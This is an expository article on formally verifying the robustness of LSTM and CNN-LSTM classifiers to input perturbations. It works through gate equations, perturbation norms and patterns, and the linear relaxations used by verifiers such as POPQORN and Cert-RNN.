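# Verifying the robustness of LSTM and CNN-LSTM networks to input perturbations

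## What it means to verify an LSTM

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as audio, text or sensor readings. It processes a sequence one time step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Verifying an LSTM means proving a mathematical statement about its outputs, rather than counting its mistakes on examples. The statement is usually that the network is robust, meaning that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot change the class the network predicts.

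Small changes to the input can fool these networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites attacks that succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text engine. In the paper's running example, an attacker could make a network classify a recording of "stop" as "go" by adding a little noise. A verifier tries to prove that no noise below a given level can change the network's classification of a given recording.

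### One step of the network

At time step t, the LSTM receives a vector xₜ, the current frame of the input, and two vectors from the previous step. The hidden state hₜ₋₁ is the layer's previous output, and the cell state cₜ₋₁ is its memory. Six equations produce the new states. The version below follows *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023), with weights W for the input, weights R for the previous hidden state, and a bias b.

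| Part | Equation |
| --- | --- |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) |
| Candidate gate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + R_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + R_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) |

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ is the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate sets what fraction of each old memory entry is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. The input to each σ or tanh is called a pre-activation. In a classifier, a final linear layer usually turns the last hidden state into one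 score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Notation varies between papers. Ryou and colleagues, for instance, join xₜ and hₜ₋₁ into one vector and use a single weight matrix per gate, which gives the same network.

Here is one step for an LSTM with a single unit, so every vector is a single number. The weights are arbitrary. Suppose the previous step left h = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and the current input is x = 1.

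| Part | With this unit's weights | Value at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forget gate | σ(0.6x + 0.4h + 0.2) | σ(1.0) = 0.731 |
| Input gate | σ(0.5x + 0.4h − 0.2) | σ(0.5) = 0.622 |
| Candidate gate | tanh(−x + 0.4h) | tanh(−0.8) = −0.664 |
| Output gate | σ(0.3x + 0.2h) | σ(0.4) = 0.599 |
| New cell state | 0.731 × 0.8 + 0.622 × (−0.664) | 0.172 |
| New hidden state | 0.599 × tanh(0.172) | 0.102 |

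The unit keeps about 73% of its old memory, loses a further 0.413 because the candidate is negative, and ends the step with a memory of 0.172. Changing x changes all four gates at once. As x rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the new hidden state falls steadily from 0.120 to 0.084.

A CNN-LSTM puts convolutional layers in front of the LSTM. A convolutional layer slides a small filter along the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position, which picks out local patterns. The LSTM then processes the resulting features as a sequence. Pal and Johnson verified two LSTMs and one CNN-LSTM that classify audio, with uses such as voice commands in cars and audio surveillance in mind. Some video classifiers also combine convolutional and recurrent layers. Verification work on LSTMs without convolutions covers a wider range of tasks. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) covers recurrent networks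 for sentiment analysis and for detecting toxic comments and malicious web addresses, and Ryou and colleagues cover speech and motion-sensor data.

### Local robustness, and what attacks can settle

Write s_j(x) for the score of class j on input x. Take one particular input x₀, and let k be its predicted class. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every input x in the perturbation set around x₀,

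s_k(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for every other class j.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent definition and bounds the smallest of these margins. Its perturbation set contains every x whose entries all lie within a perturbation radius ε of the matching entries of x₀. Other sets are possible, such as one that allows changes to only one frame.

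A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one recording. Pal and Johnson contrast this with a global property, which must hold over the whole input space. Robustness in the form above can't hold globally for a network with continuous scores that predicts more than one class, because some inputs are so close to the border between two classes that a tiny change moves them across it.

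Local robustness is refuted by a single input x in the perturbation set that gets a different class, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on x. Attack algorithms look for such inputs, often by following the gradient of the scores. But an attack tests only a tiny part of the set. When it finds nothing, either no such input exists or the search missed it, and its result doesn't show which.

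Attacks do miss counterexamples in practice. Du and colleagues describe a defence against character-level changes to text that looked effective until a later attack broke it with a more computationally intensive search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that standard gradient attacks struggle to find. One entrant in the same competition, SobolBox, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if the output range it has explored contains no violation. Its developer calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

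Attacks are useful alongside proofs because the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction lies between the largest radius a proof can certify and the size of the perturbation an attack needs. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, searched for the largest radius they could certify for each input and compared it with the size of the perturbation an attack needed. If the two values are far apart, the attack may be weak, the proof method may be loose, or both.

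### Proved, counterexample found, unknown

A verifier is sound if it never calls an input robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness is essential for users, because a "robust" verdict from an unsound tool is little better evidence of robustness than a failed attack. The competition's scoring also prioritizes soundness. Ladner and colleagues award ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample, zero for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

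Complete methods typically encode the network exactly and pass it to a constraint solver, and Du and colleagues regard them as difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks. This is expected in theory because finding the smallest change that fools a ReLU network, the simplest common kind, is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst case.

LSTM verifiers therefore mostly rely on relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear function with simpler bounds, usually linear, that enclose it over the range its input can take. The resulting calculation covers every output the network can produce, plus some it can't. If none of these outputs gives a wrong class, the input is robust. If one does, the misclassification may be real or an artefact of the relaxation.

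The one-unit LSTM is small enough to illustrate each outcome. Let x range from 0.9 to 1.1, keep the previous states fixed, and suppose the network predicts class A whenever the new hidden state exceeds some threshold. The crudest relaxation takes the lowest and highest values of each gate over that range and combines the worst cases. This gives bounds of 0.071 and 0.134 for the new hidden state, which actually stays between 0.084 and 0.120.

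| Threshold for class A | Is the prediction really robust? | What the verifier has | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | Yes | A lower bound of 0.071, above the threshold | Proved |
| 0.08 | Yes | A lower bound of 0.071, below the threshold, and no counterexample | Unknown |
| 0.09 | No | The input x = 1.1, where the hidden state is 0.084 | Counterexample found |

At a threshold of 0.08, the network is robust but the verifier can't prove it. Tighter bounds help, though even the tightest bounds on each function separately may not be enough. Ryou and colleagues give an example with a single LSTM cell and two classes, where the proof must show that the correct class scores higher than the other for every input between −1.2 and 1.2. The difference between the scores is always positive, but the tightest linear bounds on the individual gate products only guarantee that it is at least −0.11,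 so the proof fails. They made the proof succeed by choosing among several valid bounds based on the final comparison.

Published results sometimes merge "unknown" with "counterexample found". Pal and Johnson give a sequence a robustness value of 1 when the lower bound for the correct class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean either that the sequence is vulnerable or that the method couldn't settle the question. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which presents the current version of the same tool, is more careful in one of its experiments. It describes the safety of the images it failed to verify as unknown and attributes this to over-approximation.

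Rounding adds a smaller complication, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the network that runs on a machine rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues checked every submitted counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment, and they put those that met the output conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. They acknowledge that numerical details of the run can still change the status of cases extremely close to the border.

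### Why LSTMs are harder than ReLU networks

Much of the progress in neural network verification came on networks built from the ReLU function, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues point out that if a verifier splits a ReLU's input range at 0, the function is linear on each side, so that neuron needs no relaxation. A ReLU network as a whole is also piecewise linear. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to propagate polyhedra (regions with flat faces) through a recurrent ReLU network and obtain polyhedra as output.

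Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no way of splitting the input range makes them linear on every piece. A verifier can reduce the relaxation error by splitting more finely, but it can't eliminate the error.

The gates also multiply uncertain quantities. In the one-unit example the old cell state was a known number, but from the second step onwards the forget gate and the memory it scales are both uncertain. The product σ(x)·tanh(y) is a surface over two variables, and it is neither convex nor concave. Ryou and colleagues note that the best linear bounds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh alone have closed formulas. The product's bounds have no such formula, so a verifier has to search for planes that lie above and below the surface. Ko and colleagues call this coupling of gates "cross-nonlinearity".

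The factors are not independent either, since every gate takes the same xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The crude relaxation above does not account for this. Its upper bound on the cell state combines the forget gate's value at x = 1.1 with the candidate's value at x = 0.9, which no single input can produce. After one step, with one unit and one uncertain input, its range for the cell state is 0.121 to 0.225, which is 57% wider than the true range of 0.140 to 0.206.

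After the output gate scales the memory, the range for the hidden state is 74% too wide, and all four gates take that range as input at the next step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, identify this feedback as a reason why scalable verifiers fail to verify inputs that are in fact robust. They worked with plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. An LSTM has the same feedback, as well as the products that its gates introduce.

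Unrolling removes the recurrence by making one copy of the network per time step and treating the chain of copies as an ordinary feed-forward network. This reduction is valid, but it makes the network larger and harder to verify. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, and the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with network size. Unrolling also leaves the curved functions and the products unchanged.

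### The methods so far

The field nevertheless began with unrolling. In 2019 Akintunde and colleagues built RNSVerify, a tool that unrolled recurrent ReLU networks and passed them to a mixed-integer solver, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) recounts. The same year POPQORN gave the first robustness guarantees for LSTMs, using planes to enclose the gate products. Cert-RNN and Prover followed in 2021 with tighter bounds, though Prover, by Ryou and colleagues, had circulated since 2020. In 2023 Pal and Johnson extended star sets, which describe a region by linear constraints, from plain recurrent networks to LSTMs and CNN-LSTMs. In 2024 Shi and colleagues added case-splitting for LSTM products to the general verifier α,β-CROWN. In 2025 Hamelbeck and Schiffer's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex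 Relaxation* instead computed a certified limit on how fast a recurrent network's output can change with its input. The newest LSTM-specific tool is DeepPrism, which chooses the upper and lower planes jointly and was introduced by Lin, Chen and colleagues in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2026). NNV3 and Lin and Hong's refinement method also date from 2026. That year α,β-CROWN, which supports recurrent networks, won the verification competition, but Ladner and colleagues' overview of the benchmarks lists no LSTM.

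## Stating which perturbations the network must withstand

To interpret a robustness certificate with a radius of 0.02, readers need to know the norm, the unit, which entries of the sequence may change, and at which stage of processing the change is applied. They also need to know which condition the verifier tests on the output, because some verifiers test a stricter condition than robustness requires.

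### Norms and units

The input is a sequence of T frames, each a vector of n values. Under the L-infinity norm, each value may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the perturbation set is a box. Under the L2 norm, the squared changes must sum to at most ε², so the set is a ball. Ko and colleagues apply the norm to each frame separately, as do Lin and Hong, so every frame has its own allowance of ε.

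The verifier uses the norm at the end of the calculation. Suppose it has found a linear lower bound w·x + b on some output. If the input is a single frame x₀, perturbed by at most ε in the L_p norm, the lowest value of this bound is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With w = (3, 4), the subtracted term is 7ε for L-infinity and 5ε for L2. With several frames, the verifier subtracts one such term per frame.

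Radii in different norms are easy to misread. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units that read MNIST handwritten digits in four frames, Ko and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.0202 in L-infinity and 0.2321 in L2. The L2 radius is eleven times larger. But if each frame holds a quarter of the image's 784 pixels, the largest box that fits inside the L2 ball has a radius of 0.2321/√196, or 0.0166, so the L2 certificate is weaker against noise on every pixel.

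A certificate that allows each frame a perturbation of up to ε guarantees a whole-sequence L2 radius of only ε. Ko and colleagues give the overall distortion allowed as T^(1/p)·ε for T frames, which is 2ε for four frames in L2. This is the size of the largest perturbation in the certified set, reached when every frame is perturbed by ε. A perturbation of size 2ε concentrated in one frame lies outside the set, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

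Readers can interpret an absolute ε only if they know the scale of the data. Lin and colleagues compare verifiers on MNIST at ε = 0.012, which is about three of the 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Percentages need even more explanation, because the reader has to know what they are percentages of. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, define noise as a percentage of each actual value, but their experiments use a percentage of the mean. The two rules give different sets of perturbed inputs. Under the first, for example, a reading of zero can't change at all. It is also unclear which mean they use. For a turbine dataset, they normalise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the normalised training data average zero. Any percentage of that average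 is also zero, so they must have used a different mean. The noise levels for the turbine are uncertain as well, since the text lists 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% while the results table lists 1, 2.5 and 5.

### Four patterns for time series

Pal and colleagues also sort perturbations into four patterns, according to which entries of the sequence may change. Pal and Johnson apply the same patterns to their audio classifiers. One of their audio datasets consists of Japanese vowel recordings with 12 features per step and up to 29 steps. The last column of the table below shows how many values can change in its longest sequences.

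| Pattern | What may change | Values free to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFSI (single feature, single instance) | One feature at one step | 1 |
| SFAI (single feature, all instances) | One feature at every step | 29 |
| MFSI (multifeature, single instance) | Every feature at one step | 12 |
| MFAI (multifeature, all instances) | Every feature at every step | 348 |

Fix the feature and the step, and give each entry the same radius in every pattern that lets it change. The sets then nest:

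SFSI ⊆ SFAI ⊆ MFAI and SFSI ⊆ MFSI ⊆ MFAI.

SFAI and MFSI overlap only in SFSI, so neither contains the other unless the sequence has a single feature or a single step.

A proof for MFAI is therefore also a proof for the other three patterns, so the share of inputs proved robust should never be higher under MFAI than under SFAI. Pal and Johnson's results for the vowel recordings break this rule. At a noise level of 50%, 68.21% of sequences were proved robust under SFAI and 74.86% under MFAI for their LSTM, and 49.13% and 65.89% for their CNN-LSTM. One possible explanation is that the perturbation sets were not nested, because the radius came from the mean of feature 1 in one case and from the mean of all twelve features in the other. The amount of noise on feature 1 would then differ between the two columns, and comparing them would show little about the effect of perturbing more features.

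Proving a network robust to several small sets of perturbations doesn't prove it robust to a larger set that contains them. Suppose the margin between two classes is 1 − d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes at two steps, each at most 0.6. Either change alone leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but both together can reduce it to −0.2, so proving robustness to changes at each step separately doesn't rule out an error when both change.

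Robustness also depends on which time step is perturbed. Pal and colleagues added single-instance noise to the last of 30 steps. When Ko and colleagues certified each point of a handwritten digit separately, the network generally tolerated larger changes to later points than to earlier ones, because a point's position affects only the points after it. A certificate for the last step may therefore be the easiest to obtain, and it doesn't cover changes to other steps.

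For the turbine, Pal and colleagues left out MFAI because it required a lot of computation and because they considered noise on all features over a long period unlikely in industry. The second reason may be right for large faults, but ordinary measurement noise slightly disturbs every reading, and MFAI with a small radius is the natural way to model it.

### Perturbing the recording or its features

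For speech, Ryou and colleagues perturb the raw recording and measure the noise in decibels relative to the signal. If x is the recording and δ the noise, the level is

20·log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|).

The maximum runs over all samples, so this is an L-infinity radius scaled to each recording's peak. At −80 dB, no sample may change by more than one ten-thousandth of the peak, and lowering the level by another 20 dB divides that limit by ten.

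Lin and colleagues test speech networks with very quiet perturbations, between −100 and −80 dB. Many audio files store samples as 16-bit integers, with values up to 32,767. At −100 dB, even the loudest 16-bit recording can change by only 0.33 units, so the perturbation set contains no other 16-bit recording. At −80 dB, the limit is about three units. A proof at −100 dB still covers a continuum of real-valued signals and is a fair way to compare verifiers, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who has to submit an ordinary audio file.

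Speech networks usually take as input features that a fixed pipeline computes from the recording, rather than raw samples. A proof that a network withstands perturbations to the recording must therefore also bound how those perturbations change the features. An early version of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou et al., 2020) describes custom relaxations for the pipeline's operations.

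| Operation | What it does | How to bound it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windowing | Cuts the recording into short frames and fades their edges | Linear, so no relaxation |
| Fourier transform | Gives each frequency a real and an imaginary part | Linear, so no relaxation |
| Squaring | Adds the squares of the two parts to get the power | A chord above the curve and a tangent below |
| Mel filters | Sum the power in bands that mimic human hearing | Linear, so no relaxation |
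| Logarithm | Compresses the range of the band energies | A tangent above the curve and a chord below |

If z lies between l and u, the chord gives z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu, and a tangent at any point d gives z² ≥ 2dz − d². The tangent can fall below zero, although z² can't. The logarithm later in the pipeline is defined only for positive numbers, so if the lower bound on a band's energy reaches zero, the logarithm has no finite lower bound unless the pipeline imposes a floor.

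Neighbouring frames usually overlap, so one sample affects several of them. Linear bounds have an advantage over plain intervals because they preserve this connection. Back-substitution replaces each quantity by its own linear bounds until only the input remains, which expresses all the features in terms of the same raw samples. Intervals lose the connection, so they allow overlapping frames to contain contradictory noise in the samples they share.

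The logarithm also makes the same noise change the features of quiet frequency bands more than those of loud ones. Suppose one frequency has a real part of 3 and an imaginary part of 4, each uncertain by ±0.1. The power lies between 23.62 and 26.42, and its natural logarithm varies by 0.11. If the parts are 0.3 and 0.4 with the same uncertainty, the power lies between 0.13 and 0.41, and its logarithm varies by 1.15, about ten times as much.

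Pal and Johnson instead perturb the extracted features. For one dataset, they generated half-second clips at 44,100 samples per second and reduced each clip to a sequence of two features, the centroid and slope of the mel spectrum over time. They then changed the features by 50% to 90% of the mean. Robustness to these changes is much easier to verify than robustness to changes in the raw audio, where each clip has 22,050 samples that could change.

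A box around the features isn't equivalent to any noise level on the recording. It may contain combinations of features that no recording could produce, and it may leave out some that faint noise would produce in a quiet passage. Extending a feature-level certificate to recordings requires a proof that every allowed recording yields features inside the box, which again means bounding the pipeline. This problem doesn't arise when the network takes measurements directly as inputs, such as a battery's voltage and temperature.

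### Replacing words

Ko and colleagues certify the network's robustness within a ball around each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. The guarantee is sound, but text changes in discrete steps. If no other word's vector lies inside the ball, the guarantee doesn't cover any actual word substitution.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define perturbations as word substitutions. Each word has a set of allowed replacements, chosen from up to eight near neighbours and filtered by a language model to avoid nonsense. An earlier attack made substitutions one at a time and recomputed the options after each, which made the full set of reachable texts hard to define. Jia and colleagues let every word change independently, which gives a typical film review in their data about 10³¹ variants.

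There are too many combinations of word substitutions to enumerate, so for each word the verifier takes the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its replacements. If two replacements have vectors (0, 2) and (1, 0), the box runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. It includes (1, 2), which may not be the vector of any word. The proof must also cover such points, so it can fail even when no real substitution changes the network's prediction for a review. Jia and colleagues make such failures less common by training the network, including its word vectors, to classify reviews correctly throughout the boxes.

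### Tolerances for regression

A network that predicts a quantity has no class to preserve. Pal and colleagues instead require the output to stay within a tolerance. Writing τ for the tolerance, the property is

‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ < τ.

The property was tested on two convolutional networks, but it applies unchanged to LSTMs. One network estimates a battery's charge, with a tolerance of ±5%, and the other estimates a turbine engine's remaining useful life, with a tolerance of ±10. The verifier computes the lowest and highest output at a time step and checks that both lie in the allowed range.

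The definition centres that range on f(x), the network's output without noise, but the experiments centre it on the true value. The experiments therefore test accuracy as well as robustness, because a prediction that is already off by more than the tolerance fails even without noise. In the turbine experiment with noise on one feature at one step, 13 of 100 time steps passed at every noise level, and Pal and colleagues observe that the network tracked the true remaining life poorly. Most of the other 87 probably failed because the predictions were already inaccurate without noise. A classification test can similarly require the network either to keep its predicted class or to give the correct one. On the vowel recordings, Pal and Johnson test only sequences that the network classifies correctly, for which the two requirements are the same.

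Pal and colleagues add a monotonicity property for the turbine, whose predicted life should only fall as the engine wears out. They check it by fitting a straight line to the output bounds over time. A falling line shows the overall trend but doesn't prove monotonicity, because individual predictions can still rise.

### Comparing the scores

A simple way to prove that a classifier is locally robust is to bound each score separately and check that the lower bound on s_k, the score of the true class k, exceeds the upper bound on s_j for every other class j. Pal and Johnson base their robustness value on this interval test. Ko and colleagues also use it, as do Lin and Hong, who correctly call it a sufficient condition.

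It isn't a necessary one. Suppose a network has two outputs that depend on a single uncertain quantity a between 0 and 1:

y₁ = a and y₂ = a − 0.1.

The first output ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from −0.1 to 0.9. y₁ − y₂ equals 0.1 for every value of a, so class 1 always has the larger output. The interval test still fails because it compares y₁ = 0, which occurs at a = 0, with y₂ = 0.9, which occurs at a = 1, and a can't take both values at once.

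Bounding the difference directly avoids this. If the final layer computes s_j = w_j·h + b_j from the last hidden state h, then

s_k − s_j = (w_k − w_j)·h + b_k − b_j,

which is another linear function of h. The verifier can treat it as an extra output and find its lower bound like any other. With C classes, this takes C − 1 bounds, whereas the interval test takes C. The difference test need never do worse, because subtracting the highest s_j from the lowest s_k already gives a valid lower bound on the difference, and the verifier can keep whichever bound is better. Ryou and colleagues use the difference test, as do Lin and colleagues, who require a non-negative gap between the true class and each alternative.

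The choice of test affects how to read published results. Ko and colleagues' certified radii depend on the interval test, so some would probably be larger under the difference test, even if the gates were treated the same way. The choice can also affect how much computation verification takes. In an illustrative example from Lin and Hong, the true class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its closest rival an upper bound of 0.21. Because these bounds overlap by 0.03, their method splits a neuron's range into two cases and verifies each one. If the two scores rise and fall together, as in the example with a, bounding their difference might have completed the proof without the split.

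## Bounding the gates of a single LSTM step

Of the three gate products in an LSTM step, the one that scales the old cell state has the form σ(x)·y and the other two have the form σ(x)·tanh(y), where x and y are the product's two inputs. Everything else in the step is a sum, which linear bounds represent exactly.

Suppose a verifier already knows that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. These limits form a rectangle. The verifier needs two planes that enclose the surface above it:

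A_l·x + B_l·y + C_l ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A_u·x + B_u·y + C_u.

Any pair of planes that satisfies this inequality at every point of the rectangle is sound. Published methods differ in which pair they choose, how much computation they use to find it, and how they ensure that the inequality also holds at points they never checked.

### Flat planes

The simplest choice sets A and B to zero, which makes the bounding planes flat and gives an interval. Ko and colleagues point out that flat planes always exist, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum and a minimum. For σ(x)·tanh(y), these extremes are easy to find because they lie at corners of the rectangle, since σ is positive and both functions increase. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the product ranges from −0.557 to 0.557.

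Those limits are exact if x and y can vary independently, but the gates of an LSTM share their inputs. If y always equals x, for example, the product never falls below −0.207, but the interval's lower limit is still −0.557.

The same loss appears in the one-cell example that Ryou and colleagues give, where the input x ranges from −1.2 to 1.2. The cell has two units, one per class, and no old memory. Every gate of unit 1 has the pre-activation x, and every gate of unit 2 has the pre-activation 0.5x + 1. Each unit computes

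c = σ(i)·tanh(g) and h = σ(o)·tanh(c),

where i, g and o are the pre-activations of its input, candidate and output gates. Class 2 is correct, so the proof has to show that h₂ − h₁ is always positive.

With intervals, h₂ is at least 0.134 and h₁ is at most 0.435, so h₂ − h₁ is at least −0.301. The actual difference never drops below 0.102. The interval bound is looser because it combines h₂ at x = −1.2 with h₁ at x = 1.2. Tilted bounds can avoid this because they depend on x.

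### Sigmoid and tanh on their own

For a function of one variable, the planes become lines. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, bending upwards below zero and downwards above it, so the choice of lines depends on where the range from l to u lies. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out the rules for choosing these lines in CROWN, the bounding method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN.

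| Range | Upper line | Lower line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely above zero | A tangent at any point of the range | The chord between the two ends |
| Entirely below zero | The chord between the two ends | A tangent at any point of the range |
| Across zero | A line from the left end that touches the curve above zero | A line from the right end that touches the curve below zero |

Take the sigmoid between −1.2 and 1.2. The line from the left end touches the curve at about z = 0.58, and by symmetry the other line touches it at −0.58. The results are

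0.230z + 0.492 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.230z + 0.508.

The band between these lines is about 0.015 high. Flat bounds over the same range are 0.537 apart.

The rule for ranges across zero has an exception. If the range reaches only a little way above zero, the touching point would lie beyond the right end. The chord then already lies above the curve and is the tightest upper line. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, give a test for this. The chord is the upper line when

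σ(u) − σ′(u)·(u − l) ≤ σ(l),

which means that the tangent at the right end, extended back to the left end, doesn't pass above the curve. (Their printed version omits σ at the two endpoints.) The mirror image of this test applies to the lower line.

These rules allow many tangents. The one that leaves the smallest area doesn't always make the final proof succeed. Two papers from 2024 therefore describe methods that choose tangents by their effect on the network's output.

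König and colleagues control the search for touching points with two settings, a starting point and the rate at which the search moves away from it. All neurons share the settings but end up with different touching points. For each image, an automatic tuner tries 150 combinations of these settings and keeps the one that gives the highest lower bound on the network's margin. They tested only feed-forward networks and report an average improvement of 25% in that bound over CROWN. The number of proofs rose only from 252 to 260 across 16 combinations of network and perturbation radius, with 100 images each. The largest improvement raised an average bound from −15.6 to −5.5, still far from the zero needed for a proof, and added one certified image.

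Chevalier and colleagues instead derive a formula for the intercept of a tangent from its slope a. The sigmoid's slope at z is 1/(2 + 2·cosh z), so the tangent with slope a touches the curve at z* or −z*, where

z* = arccosh(1/(2a) − 1).

The upper line is then a·z + σ(z*) − a·z*, and the lower line is a·z + σ(−z*) + a·z*. For a = 0.2, z* is 0.962 and the upper line is 0.2z + 0.531. A verifier can tune each slope by gradient ascent on the final bound, as long as it keeps the slope between two limits that depend on the range of z. For the upper line between −1.2 and 1.2, those limits are 0.178 and 0.230.

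Chevalier and colleagues tested this on randomly generated sigmoid networks with four hidden layers, against α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes its relaxations. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were tighter in all 20 comparisons, but by about 1% at most. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, their bounds ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter. They attribute the looser results to their pre-activation bounds, which came from plain intervals, while α-CROWN computed tighter ranges first. A wide range can make even the best possible line looser than an ordinary line over a narrow range.

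Tunable sigmoid bounds are not yet standard in general tools. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a fast C++ program for computing bounds on neural networks. Luna tunes slopes for ReLU but uses fixed lines for the sigmoid. Its list of supported operations includes neither tanh nor the product of two variables, so it can't yet handle an LSTM's gates.

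### The product as a surface

The LSTM methods described below bound the surface σ(x)·tanh(y) directly with planes. Multiplying a line that bounds σ(x) by a line that bounds tanh(y) doesn't give a plane, because the product contains the term x·y, which would need its own relaxation.

On the square where x and y both range from −1 to 1, one valid pair of planes is

−0.13x + 0.25y − 0.177 ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.13x + 0.25y + 0.177.

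If y equals x, the lower plane becomes 0.12x − 0.177, which is never below −0.297. That is much closer to the true minimum of −0.207 than the interval bound of −0.557 is.

At the centre of the square, these planes are 0.354 apart. Apart from rounding, no valid pair can be closer there, because the upper plane must stay on or above the surface at two opposite corners and the lower plane must stay on or below it at the other two. The smallest possible gap shrinks quickly with the rectangle, and it is 0.113 when x and y range only from −0.5 to 0.5. Tight pre-activation bounds therefore both shrink the rectangle and let the planes fit the surface more closely.

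### POPQORN: searching by gradient descent

Ko and colleagues' POPQORN finds each plane by using gradient descent to solve a constrained optimisation problem. The unknowns are the plane's three coefficients, and the plane must stay on one side of the surface over the whole rectangle. Because the coefficients depend on the ranges of x and y, POPQORN must repeat the search for every unit, time step and input, and whenever the perturbation radius changes.

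The constraint is difficult because it must hold at the point where the plane comes closest to crossing the surface, and that point moves as the plane tilts. Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns for a single lower plane: three coefficients, two coordinates of the critical point, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. They criticise the search for requiring a lot of computation and note that it isn't guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

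Ko and colleagues certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.0202 for a four-frame LSTM, but successful attacks on it needed an average perturbation of 0.2546, more than twelve times as large. Loose planes probably account for part of that gap.

### Cert-RNN: zonotopes and case analysis

Cert-RNN, by Du and colleagues, replaces the search with formulas. It describes uncertain quantities with a zonotope, which writes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms:

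z = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a_N e_N, with every e between −1 and 1.

If two quantities depend on the same source of uncertainty, their expressions share the same variable e, so a zonotope represents how they vary together. A weighted sum of these expressions has the same form, so the zonotope loses no precision in the linear parts of an LSTM.

A nonlinear function needs a new noise term to cover the relaxation error. If x = 1.2e₁, the sigmoid band from earlier becomes

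σ(x) = 0.5 + 0.276e₁ + 0.008e₂.

If a later layer subtracts 0.23x, the e₁ terms cancel and the result lies within 0.008 of 0.5. Interval arithmetic would only place it between −0.04 and 1.04.

Because the new term ranges equally far above and below zero, the upper and lower lines must be parallel, and the height of the band between them depends on their common slope. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method for feed-forward networks, uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends of the range. Between −1.2 and 1.2 that slope is 0.178, which gives a band 0.110 high, about seven times the height of the best band. Cert-RNN chooses its slope using tangents, and Du and colleagues show that its band is tighter than DeepZ's.

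For the products, Du and colleagues considered the possible positions of the two ranges and derived explicit formulas for the planes in each case. Soundness therefore depends on the mathematical argument for each case rather than on a numerical search. Each plane also takes a small, predictable amount of computation.

For products, the parallel planes that enclose the least volume can ignore one of the inputs. On the square from −1 to 1, these planes are 0.384y ± 0.18, which do not depend on x. They enclose only about 2% more volume than the tilted pair above, but if y equals x, their lower bound on the product falls to −0.564, slightly below that of the flat planes.

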